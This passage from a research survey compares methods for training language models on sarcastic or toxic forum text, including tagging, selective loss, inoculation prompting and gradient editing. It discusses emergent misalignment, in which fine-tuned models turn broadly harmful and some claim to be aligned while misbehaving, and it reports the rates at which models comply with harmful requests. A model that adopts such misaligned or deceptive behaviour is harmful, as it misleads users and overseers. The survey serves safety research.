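Suppose a model is equally likely at the start to play a rude friend or a bully. If the friend is twice as likely as the bully to write each rude but helpful answer in the training data, ten such answers make the friend 1,024 times as likely as the bully. If the answers are instead one-line insults that both characters are equally likely to write, the odds stay even however many there are, and the bully may appear when somebody asks for serious advice. Training does not carry out this calculation exactly, but the example shows why in-group insults without the surrounding thread might be riskier than profane answers that are obviously helpful.

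One of Betley and colleagues' controls fits this account well. Training on insecure code did not make the model misaligned when users had asked for the code for teaching purposes. The code was still insecure, but writing it no longer implied a bad character. Inoculation prompting, which requests the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt, relies on a similar idea.

The evidence also fits the idea that the characters existed before fine-tuning. Steering can bring them out of a model that has had no bad training, and a few examples of good behaviour are enough to bring the assistant back. Vetter and colleagues report that another study produced broad misalignment without any training, by putting narrow bad examples in the prompt. Grok's instructions to match threads full of extremist posts may have worked in a similar way.

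Other results are harder to fit to a single character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models behaved badly and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved badly but identified as aligned AI systems. The second group counts against the idea that the models adopt an openly villainous character, but a deceitful villain would also claim to be good. A model's self-description, like a troll's denial, therefore can't settle whether one character explains the behavior.

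Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep the characters it plays distinct. They had four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, answer a morality questionnaire while playing 100 characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide. Each model gave 30,000 ratings from 0 to 5 in its original form, after training on insecure code, and after training on secure code.

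Training on insecure code pushed the answers towards the ends of the scale. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The models also answered less consistently when asked the same question again as the same character. On average across the four models, a measure of this consistency fell by 75% after insecure training and by 60% after secure training, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning in general. The models' general knowledge did not measurably decline.

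Costa and Vicente also looked inside one of the models, Qwen3. They measured how many directions the activations used to distinguish 1,000 characters, with a quantity called the participation ratio:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. If ten directions share the variation equally, the ratio is 10, and if one direction has all of it, the ratio is 1. Moving every character equally towards evil would not change the ratio. In the final layer, the ratio fell by 10.5% after insecure training, about 7 percentage points more than after secure training. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only about half a percentage point, and the comparison uses only one training run for each condition.

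Costa and Vicente's best argument against a simple change of character comes from the questionnaire. When the original models played a toxic person, their scores for caring and fairness dropped. After insecure training, most models that were not playing anyone kept high scores on both. Costa and Vicente argue that a change of character can still happen alongside a breakdown in a model's ability to keep characters apart. But if that ability had broken down badly, 120 examples of secure code should not have restored GPT-4o's behaviour so easily. Giving the questionnaire to a repaired model would show whether the ability had come back too.

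A third account doesn't involve a character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) uses the original model's activations to measure how similar each test prompt is to the training prompts, and finds that this similarity predicts how harmful the fine-tuned model's answer will be. If so, misalignment spreads like any other learned behaviour, mainly to similar prompts. Costa and Vicente note that prompting a model to be evil produces a different pattern, which is evidence against a general switch to an evil character. The account does less to explain why training on bad car advice should lead to answers about bank robbery in particular.

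Other researchers look for a common mechanism. Vetter and colleagues cite work by Minegishi and colleagues, who explain emergent misalignment by the overlap between a training set's features and toxic ones. This is close to the entanglement that Li and colleagues tried to reduce with 4chan posts. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) takes the view that different kinds of harm share one mechanism. It counts an answer as emergent misalignment only if it falls outside the subject of the training data. This excludes, for example, bad answers to the standard test question "How do I make a quick buck?" from a model trained on risky financial advice.

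These accounts make different predictions about an assistant fine-tuned on friendly forum banter. If training selects a character, the assistant should tease people in every kind of conversation and become hostile only to the extent that a bully could also have written the banter. If training blurs the characters, it should become erratic in any role, including the tour guide's. If its behavior depends on similarity to the training data, it should be rude in casual chat and normal when somebody asks about a mortgage. The profanity experiment is a first step towards testing these predictions, but it did not include other roles for the model or measure how similar each question was to the training data.

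## Does labelling the text work better than deleting it?

Models trained on labelled text have mostly produced less toxic output than models trained on filtered text, at least among small models, provided the developer asks for harmless text when the model writes. But the labels come from toxicity classifiers, which often mistake jokes for hostility and miss hostility that is politely worded. Other methods leave the text as it is and change how the model trains on it. One of these, selective loss, looks better suited to forum threads, though it relies on the same classifiers.

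### A tag in front of the text

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, tried two kinds of tag. They cut their corpus into passages of 2,000 tokens and scored each one for toxicity with Perspective. In MEDA, they put "toxicity: 0.5" in front of passages that scored 0.5 or more and "toxicity: 0.1" in front of passages that scored below 0.1. In INST, they used a sentence such as "This is a toxic post. Post:" or its non-toxic counterpart. They left passages that scored between 0.1 and 0.5 untagged, along with one in ten of the toxic passages, so that the model would also see toxic text in its usual form.

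After training, the researchers put the non-toxic tag in front of each prompt and measured how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. Averaged over four models with 357 million or 1.3 billion parameters, MEDA cut this rate by 54% and INST by 61%. A mild filter, which replaced passages scoring above 0.5 (about 4% of the text) with harmless ones, cut it by 17%. Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter more than halved toxic output on toxic prompts, but it removed 78% of the documents.

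Nearly all of the benefit came from the tag in the prompt. Without it, INST's gain fell by 54 percentage points to about 7%, less than the filter achieved. The model learns to write both kinds of text, and whoever writes the prompt uses the tag to pick one. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that the toxic tag would make the model produce toxic text, which matters if a developer publishes the model's parameters.

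Li and colleagues also tried both methods alongside their 4chan experiment, with the same measures of toxicity and loss.

| Model | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, no tags | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| MEDA | 22.02 | 28.32 | 2.71 |
| INST | 18.99 | 30.09 | 2.73 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |

The tags roughly halved toxicity on ToxiGen, but on RealToxicityPrompts MEDA reduced it by only 9% and INST by 3%. MEDA may have done poorly because, as Li and colleagues describe it, it attaches the exact score from Perspective. When Prabhumoye and colleagues tried that version on one of their models, it cut the rate of toxic output by 7%, compared with 36% for the version with two fixed values. This doesn't explain why INST did even worse. Li and colleagues prefer adding toxic text without tags, partly because tags fill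 the corpus with artificial strings.

### Tagging from the start of training

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tagged individual sentences, a method they call conditional training. They scored every sentence in a corpus of 3.3 billion tokens with the toxicity classifier Detoxify and put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of each one. When generating text, the trained model starts from the "good" marker. Its text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, about 13 times lower than the 0.0141 for a model trained normally.

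Of the five methods Korbak and colleagues compared, conditional training had the best balance of low toxicity and general ability on this task, and filtering was a strong second. The models were tiny, with 124 million parameters. The researchers also had another language model search for prompts that provoked offensive replies. After ten rounds, the tagged model was still up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary one, but its toxicity score was rising with no sign of levelling off.

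Tagging worked better when it started early. Korbak and colleagues trained one model normally on half the data and used feedback only for the rest, and it remained more toxic than a model tagged throughout. *Safety Pretraining* found a similar pattern in 2025 with 1.7-billion-parameter models. It inserted a warning marker at about 5% of the positions in unsafe documents. As the model wrote, a search procedure looked one step ahead and discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to be followed by the marker.

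They then briefly trained the models on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training, and counted how often each model complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus unsafe text rewritten to explain the risks | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |
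| The same, plus the warning marker and search | about 8% |

Deleting everything but the safest text made the model slightly worse than doing nothing. The researchers think this is because the model had never learned to respond to unsafe material. The marker helped much less when they introduced it only in post-training, and the rate was then about 30%. But this test concerns harmful requests, and a model could get better at refusing them without getting better at understanding jokes.

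### What should the tag on a joke say?

If a classifier misses a hostile post, a filter leaves the post in the corpus, but a tagging system may also mark it as non-toxic, the tag the developer will later use to ask for safe text. In Metin and Keküllüoğlu's Turkish test, fine-tuned classifiers missed most of the sarcastic hatred, including many entries of mock praise. If such entries scored low enough to be tagged non-toxic, the model would learn mock praise of refugees as an example of safe text.

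Mislabelling harmless text as toxic does less damage than deleting it, because the model can still learn the register. But the model will avoid that register whenever the prompt has the non-toxic tag. A tagging system built on GPT-4.1 would have grouped more than half of the harmless sarcastic entries in the Turkish test with abuse.

Tagging sentences individually is awkward when a joke takes two. In the example of the man who demands the ban and then adds that he has lived in Millbrook for forty years, conditional training might tag the first sentence "bad" and the second "good". That is better than deleting the first sentence, because the model still trains on both together, but neither tag indicates that the second sentence changes the meaning of the first.

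Someone also has to decide how to tag the bare Millbrook post, which could be a joke or a sincere demand. A wrong choice between "toxic" and "non-toxic" would either treat a parodist unfairly or excuse a bigot. Leaving the post untagged, as Prabhumoye and colleagues did with text that had middling scores, reflects the doubt but gives the model no help.

A tag can instead record where the text came from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained on documents with their web addresses attached. Prompting these models with Wikipedia's address made their output less toxic, and it did the same for a model trained without addresses. For a forum page, the address would restore the board's name, which text extraction often strips out. The model could then learn that most such posts on the Ashby forum are jokes, without anyone having to judge each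 post. The weakness is that sincere posts on the board get the same tag.

A written comment could carry more information than a label. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, had a language model rate documents and write a critique of one or two sentences for each. They then trained models on documents preceded by either a five-level quality label or the critique. In one experiment, a model with 7.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch with labels on part of the data, averaged 48.7 on a set of standard tests, compared with 43.1 for a model trained without labels. Models trained with critiques scored 2.6 points higher on average than those trained with the other forms of feedback.

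Their ratings cover writing style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, but not toxicity. A one-line joke would probably rate badly on most of these. But with different instructions, the same method could produce a note such as "exaggerates the previous poster's complaint about parking, probably as a joke". The model writing the notes would need to see the thread, and its mistakes about sarcasm would end up in the notes.

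### Reading the text without learning to write it

Models trained on tagged text still learn to write abuse, even if they usually avoid it. Selective loss is meant to prevent this by letting the model read the flagged text as context without training it to predict that text.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, call their version SLUNG. A classifier first flags the risky sentences in a document. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, the loss for that token depends on whether it is in a flagged sentence:

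- ordinary token: −log p
- flagged token, masked version: 0
- flagged token, unlikelihood version: −log(1 − p)

Suppose the model gives a flagged token a probability of 0.2. Under ordinary training the loss is 2.32 bits, and training raises that probability. In the masked version the token is not a target, so its loss is zero. In the unlikelihood version the loss is 0.32 bits, and training lowers the probability. All three versions let the model use the flagged words to predict the harmless ones that follow, so training still encourages it to understand them.

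The researchers tested this on real forum text by training an almost finished one-billion-parameter OLMo model on a final four billion tokens. About 5% of these tokens came from Reddit documents that had failed the Dolma corpus's toxicity filter. Deletion would have removed all of this Reddit text, although only 16% of it was in sentences that the classifier rated as definitely toxic and 46% was in sentences it rated as not toxic.

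They then used Perspective to measure how toxic the model's continuations of 2,000 prompts were, and tested how well a probe on its activations could separate toxic from harmless comments. A model trained normally on the Reddit text wrote the most toxic continuations. A model that never saw the Reddit text wrote the least toxic ones but was the worst at recognising toxicity. Both SLUNG versions recognised toxicity better than the normally trained model and wrote much less of it. The advantage remained after some post-training. Training only on the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the improvement seems to have depended on the toxic ones.

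The unlikelihood model, which was penalised for using flagged words, predicted harmless Reddit text less accurately than the masked model. Its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 17.91, compared with 17.14. The penalty may have pushed the model away from Reddit's way of writing in general. That would do more harm than good for in-group joking, where harmless and hostile posts share most of their vocabulary.

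A second experiment shows more exactly what a model can learn from words it doesn't have to predict. The researchers trained models on facts about invented authors, treating the authors' names as the flagged text, and then asked the models questions that contained those names.

| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None on these authors | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
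| Masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% |

Without this training, the model mostly copied names from the questions. The masked and unlikelihood models rarely used the names, writing "he" or "she" instead. They gave fully correct answers about three-quarters as often as the ordinarily trained model.

Selective loss suits forum irony better than tagging does, because prediction rewards a model for recognising a joke only when the joke affects the text that follows. Suppose a classifier flags the Millbrook post and someone replies, "He has lived there for forty years." Selective loss doesn't train the model to write the demand, but still trains it to understand the demand well enough to predict the reply. This works only if the corpus keeps threads together. In Dolma, a flagged one-sentence comment would have nothing after it, so the model would learn almost nothing from it.

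The method also works poorly on threads in which everyone is rude. If the classifier flags the joke and all the friendly insults that answer it, nothing in the thread is left for the model to predict. And if the classifier misses a hostile post because it is polite, the model learns to produce that post as it would any other text.

Masking can be a drawback when the aim is to keep a model from learning a subject, as Rathi and Radford tried to do with medicine. They compared masking medical words with replacing them by a placeholder, and note that a model may still learn something about masked words because it reads them, even though it isn't trained to predict them. For their largest models, they estimate that replacing the words multiplied the computing power needed to learn medicine by more than 7,000, while deleting whole documents multiplied it by about 30. A developer who wants a model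 to understand forum jokes without imitating them, however, wants it to learn about words it doesn't predict.

### Asking for the behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting is used in later training, when a developer fine-tunes a model on examples that teach something useful along with something unwanted. The developer adds an instruction to the examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes it after training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the added instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered other questions in English and still often used capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals, the model answered in Spanish without them.

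They then added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training data known to cause emergent misalignment, including insecure code. The misalignment almost disappeared, although the model still wrote insecure code. Their dataset of odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also caused some misalignment, and the same instruction reduced it. This result resembles the hobbyist experiment with scatological answers, and suggests that inoculation might help when a developer fine-tunes an assistant on crude but harmless humour.

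Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model's overall character less. The instruction therefore has to describe the behaviour. An irrelevant string of characters didn't work, and neither did a similar-looking instruction that left out the code's flaws. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions which draw out the behaviour more strongly before training protect better afterwards. Such instructions can be hard to write for a model that refuses bad requests. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its instructions often failed to draw out bad medical advice, possibly for this reason. Asking the model to play a villainous advisor drew out more misbehaviour.

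O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, combined this idea with a tag. Before post-training, they used about 300 million tokens of invented documents to teach a base model with 120 billion parameters a new word for a special mode in which AI systems may misbehave. They then trained the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with an instruction saying it was in that mode, and tested it without the instruction. Its rate of misaligned answers was 0.21 on questions like those in the training data and 0.17 on broader tests. A model that had the instruction but not the documents had rates of 0.49 and 0.41.

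An ordinary inoculation prompt did better on the advice questions and about as well on the others. The results did not hold up reliably in models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. Prompts that resembled the training instruction brought some of the misbehaviour back, even without the new word. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write insecure code" still produced broader misalignment in their inoculated model.

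Some of O'Brien and colleagues' training answers were in German, in verse or in imitation Shakespeare. The most useful finding for forum text is that the model kept using these styles to some degree even as its misalignment fell. A developer who wanted an assistant to learn a forum's register without its hostility could try the same approach, using an instruction that asks for hostility. An instruction to write like a forum regular might suppress the register itself.

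German and bad medical advice are easy to tell apart, though, whereas an in-group insult looks hostile and is part of the style. Inoculating against hostility could therefore remove friendly insults too. Leaks are also a bigger worry here, because users of X asked Grok for "vulgar" comments, and such a request may be similar enough to the training instruction to bring back the behaviour that instruction was meant to contain.

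### Changing the lesson instead of the text

Tags and inoculation control what a model writes, but they don't necessarily stop it from believing what it reads. Slocum and colleagues found that a warning notice on false documents did little to stop models from believing them. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) describes a later study by Mayne and colleagues that confirmed this result and named it Negation Neglect. Mayne and colleagues also trained models on examples of bad behaviour labelled as forbidden, and the models adopted the behaviour almost as often as when the examples had no label.

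This result differs from the success of toxicity tags, but the tests were also different. Prabhumoye and colleagues put a tag in the prompt when their models generated text, and Korbak and colleagues did the same with their marker. The prompts in the warning-label tests contain no label, so nothing in them indicates which kind of text to produce.

Penman's method changes the training step instead of adding a warning. For each document, training calculates a gradient, the small changes to the model's parameters that would make the document more probable. A module called Goggles reads the model's activations and this gradient, and adds a correction. Penman first trains Goggles by comparing two models' answers to questions about a document. One model has learned the document through Goggles, and the other has been told that the document is fictional. Goggles gradually learns corrections that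 bring the first model's answers closer to the second's. Penman then freezes Goggles and uses it on new documents.

In tests on Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, models fine-tuned on documents with explicit warnings identified the documents' claims as fictional about 9% of the time. Models trained through Goggles did so about 91% of the time, with results between 76% and 94% on four tests. Scores on two tests of general ability did not fall. When the documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, Goggles kept the model from treating this claim as true through 656 training steps.

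Language models wrote all the planted documents. Some imitated Reddit threads, but none were real forum posts, and the paper does not test jokes. The method has only worked on small add-on parameters in one model. Each new kind of framing also needs its own module, which takes about 190 hours of computing on high-end chips. A simpler approach, which trains the model to copy a well-informed teacher's answers while it learns the documents, did about as well on the two tests where Penman tried it, but it needs new questions for every subject.

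Goggles could be useful for irony because it can convey where a text came from, as well as that it is fiction. In another version, Penman trained the module to attribute documents to a safety test by a named organisation. The model then usually mentioned the test when asked whether the claims were real, and never mentioned it when asked unrelated questions. A module for "posted as a joke on a forum" might let a model know about the Millbrook ban without believing in it. Someone would still have to choose which posts go through the module. If sincere demands went through too, the model would learn that nobody in Ashby ever wanted the ban.

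### The methods compared

Selective loss on whole threads, with the board's name attached, looks like the best starting point for forum text. It keeps what a model needs to recognise a joke and avoids teaching it to write the sentences most likely to be abusive. The evidence is indirect because none of the experiments described here compared these methods on ironic posts, so the entries below are predictions from what each method did with other text.

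| Method | Harmless jokes kept | Disguised hostility limited | Knowledge of the style preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Only those the classifier passes | Poorly, because polite hostility passes too | Weakened, more so with stricter filters |
| Keeping everything | Yes | Not before post-training, which may then work better | Yes, for both reading and writing |
| Tagging | Yes, but some end up under the toxic tag | Poorly, and missed posts may get the non-toxic tag | Yes, though the non-toxic tag may suppress it |
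| Selective loss | Yes as reading material, but the model doesn't learn to write flagged ones | Only if the classifier flags it | Mostly for reading, if threads stay whole |
| Gradient editing | Yes, if someone identifies them as jokes | Unknown, and sincere hostility could pass as fiction | Unknown, since the tests measured beliefs and not style |
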